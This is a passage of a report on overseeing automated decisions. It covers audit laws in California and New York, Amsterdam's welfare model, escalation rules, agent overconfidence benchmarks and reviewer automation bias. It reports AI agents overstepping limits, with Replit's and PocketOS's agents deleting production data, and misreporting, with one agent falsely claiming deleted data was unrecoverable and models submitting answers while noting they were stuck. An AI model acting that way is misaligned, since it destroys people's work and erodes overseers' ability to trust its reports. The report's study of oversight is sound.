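Auditors of every kind reported having little power over what happened after an audit. Of the 43 who answered, 28 lacked a commitment from the company to fix problems within a set time, and 23 could not require changes before deployment. Four in five had recommended at least one change that the company did not make.

Raji returned to the problem in *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which argues that policymakers should learn from audits in other fields. In those fields, companies have compromised auditors' independence by choosing, paying or employing them, and have used non-disclosure agreements to keep findings secret. The paper proposes designing the whole audit system so that third parties can take part, with their access and independence settled in advance. Commercial practices may become established before such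 a system exists. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a field driven largely by traditional auditing firms, standards bodies, share prices and venture capital.

California has now made rules for the hired auditors. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1405, together with a companion law, SB 813, on how outside organisations can verify compliance with the state's AI rules, as CIO Dive reported. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may check a company's AI controls for compliance with state law. They must

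- have no financial, business or employment tie to the company that could impair their judgement,
- refuse to audit work they helped to design or run,
- keep anyone who had a significant role in the matter at the company within the past 12 months off the audit, and
- list in each report what they did not assess and what evidence they could not get.

Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the state can remove an offender from the register. An ordinary fee does not count as a conflict of interest, so the company still chooses and pays its auditor. The company also receives the report, and the law does not require it to publish the findings or delay a launch. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit, but the final version only forbids them to seek one during the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's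 rules instead.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft of AB 1405 as "premature", according to Citizen Portal, arguing that there are no objective standards for judging an AI audit. Standards are lacking in practice, as only 7 per cent of the practitioners Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed used a standardised framework and tools. AB 1405 asks auditors to follow recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", so for now registration will show who the auditor is but little about the quality of the audit.

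### Local Law 144 in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial decision software. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary with the impact ratios on its website and notify applicants. The audit is formally a condition of release, but the law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool with a ratio of 0.3 can stay in use, subject to ordinary discrimination law.

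Few employers published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers, starting some months after the law took effect. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Gerchick and colleagues searched until November 2024 and collected 116 audits, in 44 reports from 31 organisations. About 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had posted an audit.

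These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it override a human conclusion. Two companies can use identical software, and the one that describes the score as a minor factor needs no audit. No outsider can check that description, so a missing report may mean that the employer uses no such tool, considers itself exempt or is disobeying the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which researchers can count the employers who comply but not those who fail to.

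Employers also had reasons to stay silent. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which comes to at most about $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. This may explain why 96 per cent of the ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues gathered were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later found that 53 per cent of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because each audit reports many ratios, and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to count towards the 53 per cent.

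The published audits were often poor evidence. The law allows "test data" when an employer has too little data, and at least one auditor used a random-number generator to make up applicants' scores, which don't show how the real tool treats people. Auditors may also combine data from several employers that use the same tool. A company can therefore post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants, even though it sets its own cut-off for who advances. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Where the auditors disclosed how many, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, or 28 per cent if the unknown applicants resembled the known ones.

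Some of this follows from how little the city prescribed. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) note that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The auditing firm Eticas reached a similar view from its own work. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) report problems with the impact ratio, the groups the law covers and the reliability of the data.

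Enforcement was weak too. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection waited for complaints, but applicants who do not know that software screened them have little reason to complain. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department found one case of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 among the same companies. The department agreed to most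 of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, who work for a firm that sells the bias audits the law requires.

The law gave researchers figures that employers would otherwise have kept private. It also led some employers to stop using hiring tools altogether, as Columbia News Service reported in *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. But Wright and colleagues concluded that nobody could tell whether the law had reduced discrimination against applicants, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

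### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam was under no such law when it tested its own welfare software. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications for its staff to investigate. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, a public list of official software, the city trained the model on past cases, and the model used 15 facts about each applicant. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* adds that none of these was a sensitive characteristic such as nationality. A model can still disadvantage a group without using such characteristics, because facts that look harmless may be more common in one group than another.

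By the same account, the model at first wrongly singled out migrants and men. The developers then reweighted the data, making some past cases count more in training and others less. After that, the city stated in the register that the model treated people more equally than current practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics, including age, nationality and country of birth. Smart Check would have passed if the audit had ended at that point.

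Amsterdam tried the model on real applications from April to August 2023. The city wanted to catch more unlawful applications, raise fewer false alarms, reduce bias and make decisions easier to explain. According to a project overview on openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and raised fewer false alarms, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The city then gave up the project. The Dutch newspaper Trouw described how it ended in *The story behind Amsterdam's abandoned efforts to use AI*.

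Journalists have described the result more harshly than the city, which called it "inconclusive". Guo and Geiger (2025), in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, treat it as a failure that raises doubts about whether such programs can ever be fair, and The Digital Speaker states that the bias had moved to Dutch nationals and women. The city's description is compatible with that shift if the pilot included too few people to distinguish a real difference from chance. Either way, the trial on live cases exposed a problem that the analysis of old data had not settled.

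Smart Check is the clearest case here of an audit and a pilot keeping a high-stakes system out of use. According to a Pulitzer Center account, Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, believed that promising early results had vindicated the approach. But the city had announced that it would decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents, and it had the authority to stop. Robodebt's officials also ran pilots, but they expanded the program despite the results.

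Other governments have tested less than Amsterdam. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that Rotterdam had never run code to check whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and that France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. But stopping had drawbacks for Amsterdam's applicants, who went back to a method that, by the city's own evaluation, produced more false alarms, and that may have been no fairer.

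### Audit-washing, and the case for outright limits

An audit can also help a bad system get deployed. Critics call it "audit-washing" when a company uses an audit to make its product look safer or fairer than the evidence supports. The New York audits include several examples. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its features were "not influenced by any biases", but its public summary omitted the number of applicants in each group. Another audit relied entirely on test data and showed every result in green. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it did not know the race or sex of most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published case in which that auditor had failed a tool.

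In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) studied AI policy in North Carolina. The state must keep track of its own systems, but its AI policies do not yet give residents an enforceable right to challenge one. They warn of "legitimacy before protection", in which visible oversight wins public trust before anyone can get a wrong decision corrected. They present this as a risk for others to test and do not claim to have measured it.

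The AI Now Institute draws a more radical conclusion. Its 2018 framework relied on assessment and outside review, but in *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* (2023) the institute warned that audits can entrench the technology industry's power. Companies control much of the access auditors need, and a narrow technical test can distract from whether anyone should use the system at all. AI Now wants companies to carry the burden of proof and governments to prohibit some uses. In 2019 it had already asked regulators to ban affect recognition, software that claims to infer emotions from a face or voice, in important decisions about people's lives.

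The argument is strongest where no test result could make a system acceptable. Software that misreads everyone's emotions equally badly would still be unacceptable with a good impact ratio, and no accuracy score could have made Robodebt lawful. Meredith Whittaker, then AI Now's faculty director, also doubted that companies would look for problems in their own systems. She told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that corporate lawyers blocked internal audits to preserve "plausible deniability around harm".

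Auditors concede much of this and conclude that audits need legal force. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 95 per cent of respondents wanted audits to be mandatory and 82 per cent wanted companies to be required to disclose at least some of the results. Auditors have a commercial interest in mandatory audits, but most of the respondents were not auditors. Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, want the authorities to collect all audits in one public place, to make employers keep old versions available and to cover more groups. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues that audits by researchers and civil society are vital alongside those that companies commission.

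Auditors disagree about how tightly to define an audit. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the auditing company Parity, feared that a vague legal duty would attract "disingenuous businesses" willing to sell easy approval. O'Neil feared that lawmakers would define audits too narrowly. New York's law supports both fears because it requires a single, narrow calculation and gives auditors broad discretion over the data used in it.

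Bans and audits can support each other more than the dispute suggests. Lawmakers need evidence to decide what to prohibit, and independent audits have supplied some of it. An audit can keep a tool out of use only if there is a limit the tool must meet. If New York had barred tools with an impact ratio below 0.8, employers would have had to repair or withdraw some of those now in use. They would also have had a stronger motive to choose flattering data, and a small employer could have failed by chance, even if it had picked five people by drawing names from a hat. A workable limit would therefore need rules on sample size, missing data and who selects the auditor, and New York has not fully settled any of these.

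## What sends a case from the system to a person

No audit can cover every booking a refund system handles, so the airline also has to decide what sends a live case to a reviewer. Wrong refusals go out unseen if this trigger fires too rarely, but reviewers have no time to look properly if it fires too often. A deployer can choose among five kinds of trigger, or combine them.

| Trigger | In the airline's refund chat | What it misses |
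|---|---|---|
| Type of decision | A reviewer handles every claim above $500 | Wrong decisions in cases that look small or routine |
| The system's own uncertainty | The software reports low confidence in its answer | Errors that come with high confidence |
| The affected person's request | The passenger disputes the refusal | People who give up, or never learn of the error |
| A limit on permissions or spending | The software cannot pay out more than $300 | Wrong refusals, which cost the airline nothing to issue |
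| Random sampling | A reviewer checks one closed case in 100 | Most individual errors |

### Sorting by type, and waiting for a request

A trigger based on the type of decision is the easiest to check, because the deployer lists in advance what the software may not decide alone. Citron would include decisions made under statutes that give an official discretion. A proposal in the Center for AI Policy's *AI Agents* selects decisions by their consequences. A professional, such as a physician or a compliance officer, would have to approve any action by an agent that could endanger life, move large sums or alter critical infrastructure. But no sensible list would cover the passenger with the rescheduled flight, who has a modest claim on an ordinary booking.

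A field experiment on Taobao, the Chinese company Alibaba's main shopping site, suggests how often a person is still needed after this kind of sorting. In August 2024 the company randomly assigned 302 of 647 customer service workers to supervise an AI agent. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba gave the agent only standardised problems, which made up less than a tenth of all chats. Even so, a person took over in 65 per cent of the 11,069 chats that the agent handled. The agent is now two years old, so that rate is a poor guide to how often people take over from current agents. The more lasting finding is about how chats went after each kind of handover, compared with similar chats that a person had handled from the start.

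| What prompted the handover | Share of chats | Length of chat | Customers who came back within a week | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A monitoring program detected a request beyond the agent's abilities | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| The program detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| The worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
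| No handover | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |

Handovers made only after the customer became frustrated went worst. They came late in the chat, and the workers who received them replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues, one of whom works at Alibaba, suggest that the workers saw little chance of rescuing the conversation. Part of the gap probably arises because the frustration group contains only customers who became upset, while the comparison chats include many who stayed calm. Matching on earlier characteristics cannot fully correct for that difference.

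The airline would do better to act on a plain request for a person than to wait until a customer gets angry, whether or not a law requires it. However, this only helps people who ask. Most recipients in the Robodebt pilots did not ask, and a department that relied on requests alone could have taken their silence for agreement.

### When uncertainty justifies a review

A deployer can work out how doubtful a case must be before a review is worth its cost. Let p be the chance that the system is wrong and C the cost of an error. If the system acts alone, the expected loss is p × C. A review costs r, and the reviewer also makes mistakes, in a fraction h of cases, so escalating costs r + h × C on average. Escalating is cheaper when

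p × C > r + h × C

and dividing both sides by C gives the rule:

p > r/C + h

Suppose a review takes 15 minutes at $40 an hour, so r is $10, and reviewers get 3 per cent of cases wrong. If an error costs $2,000, the threshold is 0.5 per cent plus 3 per cent, or 3.5 per cent. If an error costs $50, the threshold is 20 per cent plus 3 per cent, or 23 per cent. An error that costs less than about $10.30 never justifies a review.

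DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the same rule but leave out the reviewer's mistakes. The system should escalate when its confidence is below 1 − r/C, and they prove that no other threshold has a lower expected cost, provided the confidence is accurate. For the $2,000 error, that threshold is 99.5 per cent, and accounting for the reviewer's mistakes lowers it to 96.5 per cent. However large the loss, escalating makes no sense when the reviewer is more likely to be wrong than the software. If the reviewer simply approves whatever the software proposes, h equals p, so the condition can never hold and the airline pays $10 for a review that changes nothing.

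Applying the rule requires deciding whose losses C includes. Suppose the passenger has had to buy another ticket, so a wrong refusal costs her $2,000, while the airline keeps the refund money and expects to spend only $50 on her complaints. The software has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If the airline counts its own loss, the threshold is 23 per cent and the refusal goes out, but if it counts hers, the threshold is 3.5 per cent and a person looks at the case.

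The direction of the bias is also predictable. A wrong payment costs the airline the whole sum, so a deployer that counts only its own losses will review generous decisions closely and let harsh ones through. This is why civil-society researchers do not want to leave the threshold to engineers. Passi and Singh argue that the people who deploy an agent must decide beforehand which errors are tolerable and who will spend time fixing them. An impact assessment could estimate what an error costs the person affected. Some losses, such as eviction or detention, have no agreed price, so a trigger based on the type of decision suits them better than a formula.

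### How many reviewers a trigger needs

An airline that counts its passengers' losses when deciding what to escalate will send more cases to reviewers, so it has to employ enough reviewers to handle them. Suppose it handles 10,000 cases a day and escalates 8 per cent. At 15 minutes each, those 800 cases take 200 hours, which would occupy 25 reviewers for eight hours each without a break. If the airline employs only ten, they have six minutes per case. If they still spend 15 minutes on each, they finish 320 cases a day and leave 480, so 2,400 cases are waiting after a five-day week.

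The airline could also raise the threshold until only 3.2 per cent of cases reach the ten reviewers. The size of its payroll would then determine which passengers get a human review. Madhulika Srikumar, who leads AI safety work at the Partnership on AI, and Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations similarly complain that engineering budgets determine which AI agent activity companies monitor, when the level of risk should (*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Tech Policy Press, 2026).

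Hurrying a review is a false economy when errors are expensive. Cutting a review from 15 minutes to six lowers its cost from $10 to $4. With $2,000 at stake, that saving disappears if the reviewer's error rate rises from 3 per cent to 3.3 per cent. With $50 at stake, the error rate could rise to 15 per cent before the airline lost money. This supports the tiered scrutiny Srikumar and Nguyen recommend, with quick checks where errors are cheap and slow ones where they are expensive. The 8 per cent handover rate may also be too low. At Alibaba's rate of 65 per cent, the same airline would need about 203 reviewers.

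### Errors that come with high confidence

The uncertainty rule has a weakness that adding staff can't fix. Nobody can observe p for a single case, so the deployer has to use an estimate, often from the software itself. If the refund agent reports 99 per cent confidence that a "rescheduled" flight doesn't qualify for a refund, its estimated chance of error is 1 per cent. That is below the threshold, so every such refusal goes out without human review.

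Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, measured how overconfident programming agents are. They gave 100 difficult coding tasks to agents running on three leading models of the time. A second agent using the same model then inspected the finished work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success |
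|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates hardly distinguished good work from bad, so the deployer could not correct them by subtracting a fixed amount. Given one successful and one failed attempt, the inspecting agent rated the successful one higher between 51 and 58 per cent of the time, depending on the model, when chance would give 50. Because good and bad work received nearly the same scores, no threshold could separate them.

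Among the remedies Kaddour and colleagues tried, telling the inspecting agent to look for bugs rather than confirm that the work was correct cut the share of failed attempts that it rated at 70 per cent or higher from 72 to 45 per cent. Checking during the work was less useful, because confidence usually fell as a task went on, whether or not the attempt would succeed. Consulting several models was also unreliable. Before work began, the three models agreed on the likely result for 87 per cent of the tasks, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right.

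These tasks were much harder than most refund claims, so the gap would not be the same size at an airline, but the overconfidence seems to be general. *Blind Spots* (2026) tested smaller and larger models on command-line tasks and found that every one overestimated its chance of success, by 13 to 41 percentage points.

### Whether agents hand over when they should

Low confidence is useful only if the agent then hands the case to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested that decision separately. They had eight models predict recorded human choices, such as whether a lender would approve a loan or a hotel guest would cancel, and then decide whether to act on the prediction or escalate the case. In the main test, they also told the models how accurate such a prediction would be.

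Given the same information, the models escalated at very different rates. GPT-5-mini escalated about half its cases when the stated accuracy was 53 per cent, while GPT-5-nano, from the same developer, did so at 91 per cent. Two other models were so cautious that the fitted line put their 50 per cent escalation point above 100 per cent accuracy. Neither size nor design predicted the result. An airline that replaces one model with another may therefore change how many passengers reach a person without changing any rules, which is a good reason to retest the handover after every update. When no accuracy was stated, the models overestimated their own in 201 of 304 comparisons.

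*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, a test from the data company Scale AI, comes closer to the refund problem because its agents lack a fact that only a person can supply. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed, blurred or contradicted 1,131 pieces of necessary information. Agents could question a simulated colleague, who answered only if the question addressed a real gap. With all the information, the models solved 75 to 89 per cent of the tasks within three attempts. When they had to judge when to ask, they solved 4 to 24 per cent.

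On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about 14 per cent of the gaps and otherwise went ahead on assumptions, while Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 per cent. In 45 per cent of one class of Claude's failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. The test is deliberately severe, since each task has three to five gaps on average and an agent that misses one fails. A refund claim may contain only one gap, but a booking label that the rules do not define is the sort that Trinh and colleagues planted.

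Trinh and colleagues trained a mid-sized model by rewarding it for relevant questions. It then asked better ones and solved more tasks, including tasks of a kind it had not trained on. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer cost four times as much as an escalation and let it reason for longer, which raised its share of correct decisions from 65 to 87 per cent. They also trained a small model to work through the cost calculation, and its decisions were almost perfect. But it relied on an accuracy figure in the prompt, which the airline would not have for an unusual booking. When they removed the figure, the model generated its own, and its score fell to about 84 per cent.

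*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes an agent that was rewarded when its confidence matched its results. The agent learned to predict which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at a given task would fail. A refund agent trained this way might flag claims for rescheduled flights as risky, but it would probably not flag an ordinary claim in which it had misread a date.

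*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports the most favourable result, for an agent that sorts customers' problems in a regulated industry. More than 90 per cent of the agent's handovers were justified, and more than 90 per cent of the cases that needed a person reached one. The team evaluated its own agent, partly on invented scenarios. Routing was also a large part of the agent's job, so a general-purpose agent may do worse. Even at 90 per cent, an airline with 800 cases a day that need a person would leave 80 of them with the software.

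Builders may also be grading transfers incorrectly. In one telecoms scenario in *MM-tau-p$^2$* (2026), an agent correctly transferred a customer with a locked SIM card to a person because it could not unlock the card itself. The language models that graded the test sometimes counted this as a success and sometimes as a failure. A builder that trains agents on such grades will teach them to keep cases they should transfer.

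### Limits on permissions and spending

A limit on what the software can do works regardless of how confident the software is. Passi and Singh mention restricted access to files and outside services, budgets for computing time, and approval before consequential actions. The airline might let its agent pay up to $300 and send larger claims to a reviewer. This protects the airline's money but not the passenger whose claim the agent refuses. To protect her, the airline would have to restrict refusals as well, for instance by letting the agent grant refunds on its own but not deny them.

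The software must also be unable to exceed the limit. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, retells the case of an investor who spent days using a coding agent from the company Replit to build a prototype with a database of business contacts. He typed his main restrictions in capital letters. On the ninth day the agent deleted the records of 1,206 executives. It also created 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told him that the deleted data could not be recovered. His restrictions were only in the prompt, and nothing in the database enforced them.

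A similar thing happened to PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single command, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent had been trying to fix a login problem. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that it used a digital key that was meant for a limited function but gave broad powers, and that the cloud provider's system required no confirmation. The founder, Jer Crane, concluded that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing", according to The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'*.

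Crane, who was consulting lawyers at the time, is the main source for these events. Techzine wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover several months of data, while Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reported that the company had its data back after two days. On either account, a key without permission to delete would have prevented the loss.

### Many approved steps, one unauthorised result

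Limits of this kind have become more important as agents do more than read and analyse. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the share of "action" tools, which let agents edit files, run code or make payments, rose from 27 to 65 per cent between November 2024 and February 2026. The figures come from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), in which a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford studied 177,436 publicly available tools. Stein estimated use from downloads and could not see whether an agent ever ran a given tool. Software development accounted for 90 per cent of the downloads, so the rise mostly reflects what programmers do. Most action tools support moderately consequential work, such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions are growing quickly.

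An agent with action tools can do harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. Huang argues that people authorise a task and permissions apply to single operations, but the harm appears only in the outcome. A log might show 47 approvals without showing the outcome they were leading to. Huang reads the Replit case as a chain of plausible steps that nobody challenged. The case isn't the best example, because deleting 1,206 records is a drastic operation that a simple block would have stopped.

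Suppose an airline's refund agent may cancel bookings, issue vouchers and close complaints. To compensate a passenger for her rescheduled outward flight, it cancels her booking, turns the value into a voucher and closes the case. Each step is within its permissions, but the cancellation also removes her flight home, which nobody at the airline authorised.

The uncertainty rule fails here too if the airline applies it one step at a time. Suppose each of the 47 steps has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. None reaches the threshold of 3.5 per cent, so none goes to a reviewer. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in the whole run is 1 − 0.99⁴⁷, or about 38 per cent. Agents repair some of their own mistakes, so the real figure may be lower, but the airline should estimate the risk of the whole run.

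Asking a person to approve all 47 steps would not solve this, since people soon stop reading such requests. Huang prefers checks on the outcome, and points to programming tools that have the user approve a description of the finished result before any work starts. A framework from Google DeepMind goes further and would let people delegate a task only if software can verify the outcome. This looks feasible for refunds. Before the case closes, a separate program could check that the passenger has the money the rules grant her and still holds her other flights, and send the case to a reviewer if either check fails. Many tasks are too open-ended for such a check, and Huang thinks that someone who hands one over is giving the agent permission to act rather than an instruction.

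An outcome check can also pass work that used the wrong method. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent them all, and because that fly happened to be typical, the answer fell within the permitted margin. The researchers discovered the mistake only by reading how the agent had done the work. Similarly, a benefit claimant would have reason to object if an agent guessed their income from someone else's records, even if the guess was right.

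### Random sampling

The other four triggers fire only when a case matches something a person or program already treats as a warning. Random sampling doesn't depend on a warning, so it can find errors the system made with high confidence and faults that nobody thought of. The airline escalates 800 of its 10,000 daily cases, which leaves 9,200. A 1 per cent sample of those is 92 cases, which would occupy about three more reviewers at 15 minutes per case.

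If the software gets one in 200 of those remaining cases wrong, it makes 46 errors a day, and the sample will contain one of them roughly every two days. The sample doesn't help the other affected passengers at the time. But in a month of 20 working days, the reviewers would find about nine errors. If several concerned rescheduled flights, the airline could correct the rule and reopen the earlier refusals. The sample also shows how often the software is wrong when it reports high confidence, which the airline needs to know to set its threshold.

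Srikumar and Nguyen take the idea from network security, where engineers may record only one in every 1,000 packets. At that rate the airline would find about one error a month, too few to reveal a pattern. Their other example, from the AI company Anthropic, suits the airline better. Anthropic runs a light check on all of its models' traffic and reserves heavier analysis for the small share that the check flags, which cut the extra computing from 23 per cent to about 1 per cent. The airline could likewise run a light check on every refusal and draw its random sample from those that pass.

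Srikumar and Nguyen also argue that restricting agents matters but is not enough without monitoring, because relying on restrictions alone means assuming that someone can predict the failures. The airline has another reason to sample refusals more heavily than payments. A wrong refusal looks like a saving in its accounts, whereas a wrong payment appears as a loss that someone may investigate.

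## What a reviewer needs in order to catch an error

Suppose the airline's random sample includes the refused refund claim of the passenger whose flight moved by nine hours. The reviewer's screen shows the booking, the label "rescheduled", the software's conclusion that no refund is due, and a confidence of 99 per cent. She may approve the refusal in ten seconds, or she may look up the rules and see that nobody wrote one for this label. Her choice depends on what she knows, what the screen shows, how much time she has and what consequences she would face for disagreeing.

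Passi and Singh set out four conditions for effective oversight of an agent: knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention. The reviewer needs to know what the system can do and where it tends to fail, for instance that it guesses when a booking has an odd label. She must be able to observe and interpret the steps behind the answer, including which version of the rules the agent consulted. She or her employer needs control over how the agent works, such as the power to limit its tools or forbid certain actions. And she must be able to pause, correct or reverse the work before the error spreads.

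Intervention depends on knowledge, observation and control, because a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it. Builders of the products that Passi and Singh observed mostly offered ways to intervene and sometimes to control the agent, and paid less attention to knowledge and observation. Passi and Singh point out that a confirmation prompt takes less work to build than a clear record of the agent's steps, and that the market often rewards software that finishes jobs without interruption.

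### The conditions at work in a laboratory

Passi and Singh studied a laboratory that builds repeatable tasks for comparing coding agents. One agent used a single fruit fly to represent the whole group, and the lead researcher, whom they call Ryo, described its work as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

An invented example shows how a wrong method can go unnoticed. Five flies move at 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 millimetres a second, so their average speed is 12. An agent that reports the middle speed instead of calculating the average also gives 12. If the fastest fly had moved at 31, the average would have been 15, but the agent would still have reported 12. A reviewer who had checked only the first answer would have trusted the agent's second answer, which was wrong.

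Reading everything an agent does is rarely practical, so Ryo looked for cues he could check at a glance. In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. Ryo plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. These legs alternate in a walking fly, so if the two lines on the plot did not alternate, something had already gone wrong.

The plot would not reveal every fault. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that carelessly moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the plot still looks right, so a reviewer is unlikely to find the error unless she already knows that such errors happen.

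The team also debated how tightly to control the agent, and so how much of the method to put in its instructions. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions. Detailed instructions cost more to run, and one supervisor worried that they would "smuggle a solution" into the task, meaning that people would have done the hard part themselves. The airline faces a similar choice. It can write an instruction for every booking label it can think of, but nobody had anticipated the label that started the passenger's trouble.

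These cases all come from one laboratory, where the researchers were looking for faults, knew the correct method and examined each run after it finished. Passi and Singh also interviewed people who build and use agents, and they took the four conditions partly from earlier scholarship. The laboratory cases therefore illustrate the framework but don't test it, and Passi and Singh do not measure how many more errors people catch when all four conditions are present. An airline reviewer probably has less time and expertise than a biologist checking a familiar experiment, but a refund claim is also easier to understand.

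### Too much to read

Observation is difficult partly because agents produce so much text. Passi and Singh cite an example from *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025). Magentic-One, a team of five cooperating agents, had to name the two US presidents' birth cities that lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a 7,230-word log that would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

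The agents' answer was also wrong. The correct answer is Braintree and Honolulu, and Epperson and colleagues chose the question because the agents consistently got it wrong. A person with an atlas and a list of birthplaces could probably have found it in less time than it would take to read the log.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested several shorter summaries to help people supervise an agent that operates a web browser. They ran three studies of 12 people each. In the first, employees of a large technology firm supervised three tasks at once with the existing display. Person and agent together got wrong one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists, and ten of twelve calculations of the savings from an aquarium pass. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed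 it, but the cart held only two.

The second study compared three kinds of summary. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary of what the task required. For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, but their final accuracy was not meaningfully better. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than users of the old display were. With 12 people, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. The extra confidence is still a concern, because a reviewer who feels sure has little reason to look further.

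People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. As the fruit fly example shows, a reviewer has to examine the method, but a tidy account of it can also falsely reassure her. For the refund claim, a useful display might put the facts next to the requirements: the new departure is nine hours later, the rules grant refunds for long delays, and no rule mentions "rescheduled". The reviewer could then see the gap without following the agent's reasoning.

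### When people follow wrong advice

Even with a clear display, a reviewer may accept a wrong answer because software produced it. Estimates of how often this automation bias occurs vary widely across experiments, partly because researchers count it differently.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate. The researchers recorded whether each estimate was above or below 25 per cent. In 67 of 560 assisted assessments, the expert switched to the AI's side of that threshold. Of those switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right judgement with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make switches more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. The figures are only descriptive because the sample had become too small for the planned statistical tests.

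The study puts automation bias at about 7 per cent (38 of 560 assessments). That total includes assessments in which the software was right or the expert was wrong from the start, so the figure understates how often bad advice overturns a sound judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on identifying aircraft and also found low rates, 9.0 per cent in one group and 3.9 per cent in the other. That experiment counted only people who followed wrong advice, not those who failed to notice something the software had missed.

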